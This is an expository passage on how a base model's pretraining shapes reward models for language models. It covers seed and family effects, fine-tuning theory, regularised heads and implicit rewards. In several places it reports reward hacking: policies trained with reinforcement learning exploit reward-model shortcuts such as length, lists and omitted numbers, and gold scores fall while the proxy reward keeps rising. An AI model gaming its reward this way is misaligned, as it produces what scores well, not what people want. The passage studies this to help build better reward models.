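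PMP also needed a second loss, which trained the network to predict the text of the better answer while it learned to score answers, much as GPT-1 had kept predicting text while it learned to classify. In tests with Reddit data, PMP without this loss helped when there were few comparisons for fine-tuning, but with more of them the model ended up less accurate than one that had skipped PMP. Training the network to predict the better answers without scoring them made little difference. Askell and colleagues suspect that a network trained only to score texts picks up trivial cues, such as length or the frequency of certain words.

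PMP changes the head as well as the body. The explanation assumes that fine-tuning has to undo old scores, which would require the head to carry over from PMP instead of starting from random weights. Some of the gain with 500 pairs could come from the carried-over head alone. Fine-tuning the PMP body with a new random head would show whether it does.

### The same recipe with another pretraining seed

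Askell and colleagues also combined two summary reward models, one that had gone through preference model pretraining (PMP) on Reddit data and one on Stack Exchange data, but this improved accuracy by only about half a point. Both models had started from ordinary language-model pretraining, and a group at Google asked how much more reward models would vary if that earlier pretraining differed too.

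For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained T5, an encoder-decoder network, from scratch five times at each of three sizes. The five runs differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and determined which part of the same body of web text each run read. They then trained five reward models from each pretrained network, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 per size and task.

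The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on comparisons like those in their training data. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more when each had to pick the best of many new summaries. The table gives the chance that two of these models picked the same summary.

| Number of summaries | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs | Picking at random |
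|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.9% | 78.1% | 50% |
| 16 | 56.7% | 40.0% | 6.3% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 26.2% | 1.6% |

Eisenstein and colleagues describe reward models as underspecified, meaning that many different scoring rules fit the comparisons about equally well. Suppose labellers prefer summaries that cover more of a post, and that these are usually longer. A network can fit most of the labels by rewarding either coverage or length. Which one it learns to reward probably depends on which is easier to compute from its hidden states, and those come from pretraining. Two reward models with the same pretrained body start with the same hidden states, so they are likely to learn the same shortcut. If that shortcut is length, both will score a long, empty summary too highly.

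A reward model is a weaker check on another reward model when both come from the same pretraining run. When one of the 3-billion-parameter models chose the best of 64 summaries, its average score for the chosen summaries was 2.88, compared with 0.67 for summaries picked at random. Other reward models from the same pretraining run gave the chosen summaries an average of 2.63, and those from different runs gave them 2.35. The apparent improvement over random summaries therefore shrank by 11% when scored by models with the same pretraining and by 24% when scored by models with different pretraining.

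It matters for ensembles too, in which developers average the scores of several reward models in the hope that their errors cancel. If each of five models has errors with variance 1, and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/5

With unrelated errors, this is 0.2. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 0.84, so four extra models bring very little.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five from the same run. Each ensemble again picked the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model judged whether that pick beat a summary from the supervised model. A single 3-billion-parameter model won 85.3% of the time, an ensemble with shared pretraining 87.3%, and one with separate pretraining 90.0%. For a chat assistant choosing among 32 responses, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5%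 and 81.6%. The larger reward model had learned from the same comparisons as the models it judged and may have shared some of their errors, so the researchers also used PaLM 2, a general language model, as a judge. For summaries, its judgments also favored separate pretraining, but for chat they showed no significant difference between the ensembles.

The advantage of separate pretraining was less consistent in reinforcement learning. Under the weakest KL penalty, summarization policies trained with 770-million-parameter reward models scored 1.43 under the larger judge with a single reward model, 1.56 with a shared-pretraining ensemble and 2.04 with a separately pretrained ensemble. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the two ensembles scored almost the same, at 2.36 and 2.37, well above the single model's 1.73.

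Some errors persisted even when the reward models were pretrained separately. In the chat comparisons, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning, lists made up about half of the responses from policies trained against three of the five reward models and against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained against an ensemble. In a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, policies learned to write short summaries and leave out numbers.

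Since all five networks had the same architecture and learned from the same web text and comparisons, the experiment can't show which of these produced the common errors. It does show that changing the seed is enough to alter a reward model's choices. Reward models from companies that pretrain on different text could well differ more.

### Different model families

Ahrabian and colleagues tested how the choice of model family affects reward models, using 40 chat models of up to 10.3 billion parameters. Half of the 30 best entries on the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024 were based on Llama 3 models. When trained on the same comparisons, the best model of similar size beat Llama by 3% to 14%, and Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 consistently did better than Llama. A base model's scores on ordinary benchmarks predicted much of its success as a reward model. The best formula they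 found used the number of parameters and scores on two coding tests, a toxic-language recognition test and an instruction-following test.

Reward models built from different model families can have similar average scores but different strengths. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same two collections of comparisons, and their averages on the benchmark were 73.3 and 72.8. On mathematics, Qwen scored 71.6 and Llama 61.7, a difference of 18 questions out of 183. On safety, Llama scored 89.6 and Qwen 79.8. Even a Llama-based reward model with 70 billion parameters reached only 69.9 on mathematics. Qwen's chat models are also strong at mathematics, and training on 350,000 comparisons did not even out the difference. The researchers report the best of several runs for each combination, so small gaps mean little, but the gaps on mathematics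 and safety are each about 10 points.

### Should the reward model share the policy's base?

Meta had started its Llama 2 reward models from chat checkpoints so that they would have the same knowledge as the policy. Malik and colleagues tested whether matching the reward model to the policy helps. They trained the same policy, the supervised version of Tülu 3 with 8 billion parameters, separately with each of 17 reward models and averaged its results on nine tasks. The policy's average was 54.1 before this training. Reward models that matched the policy raised its average to about 60, whether they had scored 50 or 68 on the benchmark. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct scored higher on the benchmark but often failed to improve the policy. Weakening the KL penalty did not eliminate the difference.

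The researchers conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy, and that developers should copy the training recipe of a leading reward model instead of downloading the model itself. Lineage here refers to post-training, since Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both descend from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. The experiment includes no reward model from another family, because a reward model with a different tokenizer is complicated to use in this kind of training, so it doesn't test the effect of a mismatch in pretraining. Meta's argument about knowledge doesn't explain the result well, since there is no obvious reason why Llama 3.1 Instruct should know less than Tülu.

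The reward models were also trained on different sets of comparisons. Those trained only on the smaller set also did badly, which Malik and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between its prompts and those used to train the policy. Because the 17 reward models vary in base, data and settings, the effect of the base alone is hard to estimate.

The mismatch did no comparable harm when the reward models only chose among finished responses. Across 113 reward models, each picking the best of 16 responses from the same Tülu policy, the correlation between benchmark score and results was 0.87. Reinforcement learning gives a policy far more opportunities to run into reward model errors that would never show up in a choice among 16 ordinary responses.

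Other experiments show that a policy and its reward model don't need to share a pretrained base. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies from the public T5 and from a small PaLM 2 model. None of these policies shared a pretraining run with its reward models, yet many improved substantially. A more recent experiment with a Qwen policy and a Llama reward model shows that a reward model from another family can also work.

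### Feeding the policy's hidden states to the reward model

A reward model that starts from the policy's own checkpoint stops matching the policy once reinforcement learning begins to change it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models agreed less and less about a policy's summaries as the policy trained, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. Training a new reward model at every step would be too expensive.

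Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, propose a cheaper way to keep up, called R2M. The reward model's body stays frozen. For each response, R2M also takes the hidden states that the policy computed at every token. A small added network, a cross-attention module, selects information from them and combines it with the reward model's own last hidden state, *h*, to give a new vector, *h*′. The head then scores a weighted average of the two:

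score = head[ω*h* + (1 − ω)*h*′], with ω = ½ + ½ cos(π*t*/*T*)

Here *t* is the current training round and *T* is the total number of rounds. The weight ω is 1 at the start, 0.85 a quarter of the way through and 0.5 at the halfway point, and a fixed minimum keeps it above zero. The reward model therefore relies on its own hidden state at first and gradually gives more weight to the policy's.

After each round, R2M updates only the added module and the head, using no new human labels. From each group of responses to a prompt, it takes the ones it scored highest and lowest and treats them as the preferred and rejected responses in a Bradley–Terry loss. A second loss term spreads the group's scores further apart.

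The researchers tried this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, pairing each with Skywork's reward model based on Llama 3.1. The original reward model was right on 72.3% of held-out comparisons. Adding the policy's states without training the new module lowered accuracy to 69.2% with the Llama policy and 68.3% with the Qwen policy. Training alongside the policy raised it to 78.6% and 77.4%, respectively.

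The table shows the finished policies' win rates against reference responses, in per cent. The chat responses come from the Llama policy, and the summaries from a separate model with 2.8 billion parameters.

| Reward model during training | Chat | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.6 | 42.3 |
| Original, frozen | 30.2 | 75.3 |
| Original, after more training on human preferences | 32.2 | 67.3 |
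| Original, head retrained on its own scores | 31.8 | 66.9 |
| Policy's states added, new module untrained | 27.4 | 50.6 |
| R2M | 38.2 | 81.6 |

Retraining the head on its own scores helped slightly on chat but hurt on summaries, so frequent updates alone can't explain the gain. Replacing the policy's states with random noise gave 26.4% on chat, so the states must carry useful information. Huang and colleagues had already found signs of this in the policy's deeper layers, where two responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than two with different labels.

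The Qwen policy also improved on chat with the original Llama-based reward model, from 15.8% to 26.0%, and R2M raised this to 31.2%. Ordinary reinforcement learning and the transfer of hidden states therefore both worked even though the policy and reward model came from different model families.

The researchers attribute the gain partly to keeping the reward model in step with the changing policy. But none of their main controls supplies hidden states from a frozen copy of the policy, which would add a second language model's representation of the text without following the policy's changes. If those states worked as well, the benefit would come from having two pretrained models instead of one.

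## Theory and experiments on putting a new head on a pretrained body

Reward models built on different base models make different choices even after training on the same comparisons, so training does not erase everything the body learned before. How much remains depends on how training changes the pretrained body when it is attached to a new, randomly initialized head. The gradients of the Bradley–Terry loss, which determine each update to the network, explain much of that change.

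### How a random head pushes the hidden states

Let *h*₊ be the hidden state of the preferred response and *h*₋ that of the rejected one. The margin *m* is the difference between their scores, in which the bias cancels:

*m* = *w* · *h*₊ − *w* · *h*₋ = *w* · (*h*₊ − *h*₋)

The loss is −log σ(*m*), and its slope with respect to *m* is −*g*, where *g* = 1 − σ(*m*) is the probability that the model gave to the wrong choice. The chain rule then gives the gradients:

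- for the head *w*: −*g*(*h*₊ − *h*₋)
- for the preferred state *h*₊: −*g* *w*
- for the rejected state *h*₋: *g* *w*

A gradient descent step moves the head *w* towards the difference between the two hidden states. It also moves the preferred state in the direction of *w* and the rejected state in the opposite direction. Because *w* is random at the start of training, the loss initially pushes the states apart along a random direction.

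A hidden state with two coordinates is enough to show the effect. Suppose the first coordinate records whether an answer is correct and the second records something irrelevant. The preferred response has *h*₊ = (1, 0), the rejected one has *h*₋ = (0, 0), and the random head is *w* = (0, 1). Both scores are 0, so *m* is 0 and *g* is 0.5.

One step of size 1 with the body frozen changes the head to (0, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0.5, 1) and raises the margin to 0.5. The whole increase comes from the informative coordinate, because the two responses still don't differ in the other one.

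If the states move as well, the head again becomes (0.5, 1), but the preferred state becomes (1, 0.5) and the rejected one (0, −0.5). The states now differ by (1, 1), so the margin is 0.5 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 1.5. The second coordinate contributes 1.0 of this, although it had carried no information about the comparison. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.201, whereas with the frozen body it fell only to 0.474, so training is going better by the usual measure.

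The damage appears on a new pair whose states training has not moved, say a correct answer at (1, 0) and an incorrect one at (0, 1). After one step, both versions of the head rank the pair wrongly, scoring the correct answer 0.5 and the incorrect one 1.0. With the body frozen, the first weight grows to 0.88 at the second step and 1.17 at the third, and the ranking becomes correct. When the body is trained too, the second weight grows at least as fast as the first after that first step, so it stays at least 0.5 ahead and the new pair remains in the wrong order however long training continues.

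A real network computes its hidden states from the text, using weights that all texts share, so the states can't be adjusted independently like free parameters. A weight update that changes one state also changes many others, including those of texts outside the training data. Updates from thousands of comparisons partly cancel, and real step sizes are far smaller than 1. The example shows the direction in which training changes the body, but not the size of the change.

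### Fine-tuning and shifted data

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, proved that this pressure can do lasting harm in a network simple enough to analyse. Their network has two linear layers. A matrix *B* turns an input *x* of *d* numbers into *k* features, and a head *v* turns the features into a prediction, *v* · *Bx*. They compared fine-tuning both layers with training the head alone, which they call linear probing. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

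- The loss is the squared error, and the training steps are vanishingly small.
- The pretrained features *B*₀ are good, meaning that they lie within a small distance ε of the ideal features.
- The training inputs span fewer than *d* − *k* dimensions, and the test inputs extend beyond them.
- Every pretrained feature responds at least a little to the directions that the training inputs leave out.

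As typical sizes, they suggest 10,000 input dimensions, 100 features and training data that span 5,000 dimensions.

The gradient for *B* is built entirely from training inputs. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data and leaves the features of perpendicular inputs exactly as they were. The head has to serve both. To predict well on the unchanged features, it would have to come close to the ideal head *v*\*. But the two layers change together, and a head that travels far from its starting point drags the training features along with it, so that the ideal head no longer fits them. Either way, some inputs get wrong predictions. The theorem turns this into a lower bound on the error *L* on shifted data:

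√*L* ≥ √σ_min × [ (cos θ / √*k*) × min(φ, φ²/‖*w*\*‖) / (1 + ‖*w*\*‖)² − ε ]

Here σ_min is the smallest average squared size of the shifted data in any direction, and *w*\* is the ideal mapping from input to prediction. The angle θ describes how the pretrained features lie relative to the directions missing from training. The term φ² = |(*v*₀ · *v*\*)² − (*v*\* · *v*\*)²| measures how badly the starting head *v*₀ is aligned with the ideal head *v*\*, and the bound grows with φ. A head that starts at zero would have avoided the error in the two-coordinate example, but it is also badly aligned by this measure, and the theorem still applies to it.

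The bound holds at every moment of training, so stopping early can't avoid the problem. But it is a weak lower bound on the error. With 100 features, σ_min and ‖*w*\*‖ equal to 1, cos θ = 0.7 and a zero head, it comes to 0.7/10 × 1/4 − ε = 0.0175 − ε. If the pretrained features are off by more than 0.0175, the bound is negative and guarantees no error at all. The theorem shows that the harm exists in principle, but its size has to be measured by experiment.

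Kumar and colleagues measured it on ten shifts between image datasets, fine-tuning large pretrained networks on one kind of image and testing them on another. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

| Training method | Images like the training data | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network from the start | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head only, body frozen | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then the whole network | 85.7 | 68.9 |

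Results vary widely around this average. In one test, with training on sketches of objects and testing on photographs, clip art and paintings, fine-tuning reached 55.5% and the frozen body 79.7%. Three of the ten shifts, with gaps of about 18 to 24 points, account for most of the average difference. Fine-tuning scored higher on the two test sets that closely replicate the training data. It also scored higher on shifted images in an experiment with a weaker pretrained network, by 71% to 66%, which is consistent with freezing helping only when the pretrained features are good.

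When the researchers stopped each run at the point where it did best on the shifted images, fine-tuning still reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for the frozen body, so overfitting late in training can't be the whole cause of the gap. They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of individual animal photographs. The average distance was 0.0188 for photographs like the training data and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The shifted photographs' features moved less, as predicted, but the difference was far smaller than in the linear model, where the features of perpendicular inputs don't move at all.

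The remedy in the last row of the table is to train the head alone until it works, then unfreeze the body. ULMFiT's gradual unfreezing is similar. In the gradients above, the states move by *g* times *w*. Training the head first makes *g* smaller, because the head already ranks most examples correctly, and turns *w* towards directions that matter. In the photograph test, this method moved features less than a tenth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did.

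With a pairwise loss, training the head alone can leave part of its random initialization in place. In the two-coordinate example, the head's second weight never changes, because the two states in the training pair have the same second coordinate. That random weight starts to change the states as soon as the body is unfrozen. A penalty on large weights, which Kumar and colleagues used in most of their head-only training, shrinks such leftover weights.

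A reward model faces the kind of shift they describe, since the policy's responses change during reinforcement learning. But their experiments cover only image classification, so they don't show whether the harm is as large for language models and comparison data. A group working on reward models studied that question two years later.

### Keeping the language-modelling loss

A developer can also protect the body by training it on a second task that needs the old features. GPT-1's auxiliary loss did this, and so did the language-modelling loss that Askell and colleagues added to preference model pretraining. They gave this loss the same weight as the preference loss and applied it to every token of the better text in each pair, including its prompt or context. They later used both losses to fine-tune every model they compared, even those that had skipped preference model pretraining. The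 benefit they found therefore came from the extra loss in preference model pretraining, not from a difference in fine-tuning.

A reward model computes its score from the hidden state at the last token, where there is no next token to predict, so the language-modelling loss constrains only the states at earlier positions. It still protects the last state indirectly, because the same weights compute the states at all positions and can't easily change to fit a randomly initialised head without making the next-token predictions worse.

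Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, cite Kumar and colleagues' result as the reason for their design. Their Generalizable Reward Model keeps the unembedding and adds a reward head beside it, so that both read the same hidden states. The total loss is

loss = (1 − α) × Bradley–Terry loss + α × text loss

They tried three text losses. The simplest, which they call SFT regularisation, rewards the network for assigning a high probability π to the preferred response *y*₊:

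text loss = −log σ(β log π(*y*₊|*x*))

The other two versions of the text loss come from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss to β log [π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)], where π_ref is the starting model. One version uses this formula unchanged, and the other leaves out π_ref to save memory.

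With β at 0.1 and α at 0.01, the text loss adds little to the total loss. If a response has a log-probability of −100, the text loss is about 10.0 and adds 0.1 to the total, compared with a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.69 when both responses get equal rewards. At log-probabilities this low, the logistic function has little effect, and the text loss is nearly the ordinary language-modelling loss multiplied by β.

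Yang and colleagues derive these losses from a hypothetical setup in which a reward model trains against an adversarial policy, which is optimized for high scores under a KL penalty. The optimal policy has a known formula in terms of the reward, and substituting it produces the DPO and SFT terms. They then replace this policy with the one defined by the separate unembedding. The two may not match, so the derivation motivates the losses but does not guarantee that they will work.

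The experiments are more persuasive. The researchers trained reward models from Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model on 8,000, 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. They tested the models on held-out comparisons from that collection and on two other datasets, HHH-Alignment, a small set about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness by Askell and colleagues, and MT-Bench, which contains human judgments of chatbot answers. All figures are accuracies in per cent, and the Generalizable Reward Model uses the SFT loss where the paper specifies a loss.

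| Training pairs | Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen body | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | Generalizable Reward Model | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen body | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Generalizable Reward Model | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
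| 400,000 | Frozen body | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Generalizable Reward Model | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 comparisons, the pattern from the image experiments appeared on one of the two shifted tests. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 3.9 points higher than the frozen body on familiar data but 3.7 points lower on HHH-Alignment, and the two were level on MT-Bench. With 40,000 comparisons or more, fine-tuning scored higher on every test. So the damage a random head does to the body seems to be mainly a problem with small datasets, at least for this model.

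The text loss helped at every size, and it helped most on HHH-Alignment. Part of the difference may come from the head. The frozen model and the Generalizable Reward Model in this table had a hidden layer of 1,024 units between the hidden state and the score, while ordinary fine-tuning used a plain scalar head. Yang and colleagues also tested a version with a scalar head on RewardBench. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the text loss raised the average from 76.3 to 79.5 with 400,000 comparisons and from 68.2 to 78.3 with 40,000. The regularised model did better with a tenth of the data than the ordinary one did with all of it. In a larger run, they trained all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. It scored 87.0, compared with 84.7 for an existing reward model with the same base and data.

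These results fit the idea that the text loss protects pretrained features, but they are accuracies, and the researchers don't report how far the hidden states moved. The text loss also teaches the network to write the preferred responses, which could help even without protecting those features. Askell and colleagues found that such imitation does little without the preference loss, which makes this explanation less likely.

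The advantage held when the scores were used to select responses and to train policies. Yang and colleagues trained reward models on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgment. Each reward model chose the best of up to 405 responses to a prompt. With the Mistral base, the responses chosen by the regularised Generalizable Reward Model reached an average gold score of about 1.5, and those chosen by the ordinary one about 0.5. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the gold scores of policies trained on ordinary reward models soon fell, while the reward they were trained on kept rising. The Generalizable Reward Model prevented this decline. However, the gold model was also built on Mistral 7B, so agreement with it may partly reflect a shared base.

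A loss that preserves useful features can't distinguish them from unwanted ones. Researchers have since audited released Generalizable Reward Models for differences in their values.

### How far a frozen body suffices

In the table above, the frozen models' accuracy on Unified-Feedback was 63.9% with 40,000 comparisons and 63.8% with 400,000, while the fine-tuned models gained 3.3 points from the same increase in data. For general preferences between chat responses, the information that people's choices depend on was either missing from the base model's last hidden state or in a form that a small head couldn't use.

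On narrower questions a frozen body can be enough. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, built reward models for safety, resistance to adversarial prompts and truthfulness from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 chat models, without changing the body. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary. Their method works as follows:

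1. Run the preferred and rejected responses through the frozen body and record the hidden state at the last token of a chosen intermediate layer.
2. Find the 128 dictionary directions that are active more often for preferred responses, and the 128 that are active more often for rejected ones.
3. Take the dot product of the hidden state with each of these directions, which gives 256 numbers.
4. Train a small network with one hidden layer of 512 units to turn the 256 numbers into a score.

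The small network has about 132,000 weights, while the fine-tuned reward models in the comparison had at least 39 million trainable weights, even with low-rank adapters. Using the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the body and about 1,000 labelled examples per task, SparseRM correctly ranked 94.4% of safety pairs, 90.2% of adversarial pairs and 93.6% of truthfulness pairs. It had the highest accuracy of the five reward models on truthfulness and beat most of the others on the remaining two tasks.

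The dictionary contributed little to this accuracy. A head that read the whole hidden state from the same layer scored 94.7%, 90.3% and 93.6%, and replacing the selected directions with random ones lowered accuracy by only 1.4 to 2.9 points. The frozen body had evidently already separated safe answers from unsafe ones, and true answers from false ones, so clearly that almost any few hundred directions were enough to classify them. This separation is less surprising in chat models, whose developers have usually trained them to refuse harmful requests, than it would be in a purely pretrained model.

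Liu and colleagues do find an advantage for the selected directions when the reward model filters training data for a policy. The policy scored 79.9% on safety with SparseRM and 78.7% with the head on the full state. On a test set of 1,000 pairs, that gap is 12 pairs, and the gaps on the other tasks were smaller. Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage to the selected directions being more robust when the policy's responses differ from the labelled ones.

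*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (Gao and Yang, 2026) needed a simple reward model for generating artificial comparisons that don't expose private data. To check that a linear model was good enough, Gao and Yang tested one against a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 on Anthropic's public comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. The linear model was right 66% of the time and GPT-2 62%, which at first looks like stronger evidence for frozen bodies.

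But the two models had different bodies. By default, Gao and Yang's linear model takes its input vectors from bge-large-en-v1.5, a separate network trained to represent the meaning of sentences. The result shows that a linear score on good frozen features can beat a fine-tuned network with weaker ones. Testing the effect of freezing alone would require either a linear head on GPT-2's own hidden states or a fine-tuned version of the sentence model.

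### Scores from hidden states and from token probabilities

DPO's formula suggests doing without a new head altogether. Any language model trained on comparisons defines a reward through the probabilities of its tokens, so the unembedding can stay and nothing random enters the network. In practice, such implicit reward models have tended to rank new responses less accurately than models with a scalar head. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, set out to find the reason. They compared these two definitions:

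explicit: r(*x*, *y*) = *w* · *h*

implicit: r(*x*, *y*) = β log [π(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*)]

In the explicit model, *h* is the hidden state after the whole response. In the implicit model, π_ref is normally the language model before training on comparisons. Both models can start from the same weights and train on the same pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them. This counts against one suspected cause, that an implicit model has the harder job because raising a response's reward means raising its probability. An implicit model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct answers grows by no more than a constant factor, so a tiny probability stays tiny. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles,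 which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit version ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly and the explicit version 98.0%, but the implicit version never wrote a correct route.

Their own explanation starts from the effect of one training step on a response that is not in the training data. To keep the mathematics manageable, they hold the body fixed. For the explicit model, the head's gradient gives the answer at once. If the unseen response has hidden state *h*′ and the step size is η, its score changes by

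η*g* *h*′ · (*h*₊ − *h*₋)

A training step changes a response's reward according to its hidden state, not directly according to its tokens. In the two-coordinate example, one step of size 1 would raise the reward of an unseen answer at (0.8, 0.3) by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A paraphrase of a preferred response therefore gains too, provided that the body gives the two similar hidden states. In this sense, how an explicit reward model scores new responses depends largely on the base model.

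The change in an implicit reward adds up contributions from every pairing of a token in the unseen response with a token in the training responses:

η*g*β² [ Σ ρ₊ (*h*′ₖ · *h*₊ₗ) − Σ ρ₋ (*h*′ₖ · *h*₋ₗ) ]

plus terms that become negligible for small steps. The hidden states here are those just before each token. The coefficients ρ depend on the tokens:

ρ = [1 if the two tokens are the same, otherwise 0] − *p* − *q* + *s*

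where *p* is the probability of the unseen token in the training context, *q* is the probability of the training token in the unseen context, and *s* is the overlap between the two next-token distributions. If the tokens are the same, ρ is positive. If they differ but each would have been likely in the other's place, it tends to be negative. Good paraphrases are full of such tokens.

Suppose a language model gives one-word answers, with probabilities of 0.5 for "Yes", 0.2 for "Sure", 0.2 for "No" and 0.1 for "Nope", and people prefer "Yes" to "No". The overlap *s* is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.34. For "Sure", ρ₊ is −0.2 − 0.5 + 0.34 = −0.36 and ρ₋ is −0.2 − 0.2 + 0.34 = −0.06, a net effect of −0.30. For "Nope", the values are −0.26 and 0.04, again a net effect of −0.30. "Sure" loses as much reward as "Nope", although it means the same as "Yes", because training changes only the rows of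 the unembedding for "Yes" and "No". The other words lose probability only because the probabilities must sum to 1, so they all lose it in the same proportion.

Razin and colleagues' main theorem generalises the example. It assumes a fixed body, one-token training responses, a small enough step size, and training pairs that both kinds of model can fit perfectly. Under these assumptions, both models learn to fit the training pairs. On pairs of tokens that never appeared as training responses, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50% throughout training, however good the hidden states are. The explicit head approaches the direction that separates the training pairs by the widest margin, and it eventually ranks correctly every new pair that this direction ranks correctly. This guarantee depends on the quality of the hidden states, so the explicit model would also fail if the body placed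 "Sure" next to "No".

When the responses were longer and all weights were trained, the implicit models did worse than chance on paraphrased answers. The researchers took prompts that ask whether a language model agrees with a statement, and wrote four agreeing answers to prefer and four disagreeing ones to reject. They trained explicit and implicit models from four small language models. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the explicit models were right 100% of the time and the implicit ones only about 2%, which means the implicit models almost always preferred the disagreeing answer.

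Results on ordinary preference data were more mixed. The researchers trained six chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters either on UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat comparisons, or on mathematics. To change the wording but not the subject, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses or translate them into French and Spanish, and they tested the models trained on mathematics on a different set of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracies in per cent.

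| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Same subjects, new wording | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics problems | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit models did better on new wording, as the theory predicts. But when models trained on chat were tested on mathematics and code, the implicit models led by almost 10 points. Razin and colleagues leave explaining this to future work. The two kinds scored about the same on familiar mathematics, where both were nearly perfect, and in the last row, where both were close to chance.

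The researchers fine-tuned the whole network in these experiments, so the scalar head's advantage on new wording doesn't depend on freezing the body. They also ruled out two simpler explanations, since explicit models kept their lead when they learned from the hidden states at every token, and implicit models did not catch up without π_ref. Their main conclusions also held for a generative judge whose score is the probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a response is good. This judge keeps the unembedding but reads a hidden state computed from the whole response, so the important difference seems to be which states the score depends on rather than whether the output layer is new.

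### Splitting the score by layer

A single linear output also makes a reward model easier to take apart. In a transformer, each layer has two parts, an attention part that gathers information from other positions and a feed-forward part (an MLP) that processes each position separately. Each adds its output to a running total, and the final hidden state is the sum. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for analysing reward models, uses this to split the score exactly:

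r = *w* · *h*₀ + Σ (*w* · *a*ₗ + *w* · *f*ₗ) + *b*

Here *h*₀ is the input embedding, and *a*ₗ and *f*ₗ are what the attention and feed-forward parts of layer *l* add. The formula treats the normalisation after the last layer as part of the head. A model with 32 layers has 65 contributions plus the bias, and each is a single number. In a language model, each contribution would instead be one number per vocabulary entry.

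Stopping the sum partway gives a provisional score at each layer. Nadaf computed these scores for about 695 RewardBench pairs in two reward models based on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. In an earlier Skywork model, the gap between the preferred and rejected response didn't reach half its final size until about 90% of the way through the layers. In ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate outputs, the gap reached half its final size 64% to 78% of the way through, with much more variation between pairs.

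The gap can form late even if earlier layers already hold information about quality. The provisional score measures only what lies along *w*, and a middle layer may hold the same information in another direction. With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, Liu and colleagues got their best average results from the 13th of its 26 layers.

The size of a part's contribution to the score can also be a poor guide to how much the score depends on that part. Nadaf replaced the output of one part at a time with its output for the other response in the pair and measured how much the score changed. On a helpfulness pair in the Skywork model, the last three feed-forward parts made the largest contributions, of 5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points, but replacing parts of the first two layers changed the score most, by up to 30 points. The rank correlation between a part's contribution and the effect of replacing it averaged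 −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM, though three pairs per model are too few for a firm estimate. The mismatch makes sense because everything the late layers add depends on what the early layers pass to them.

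## Audits of released reward models: values inherited from the base model

Many users download a finished reward model and see little of its training, but they can still examine it by checking which responses get high scores. A team at Oxford audited ten released reward models this way, then trained its own to find out where the differences came from.

### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

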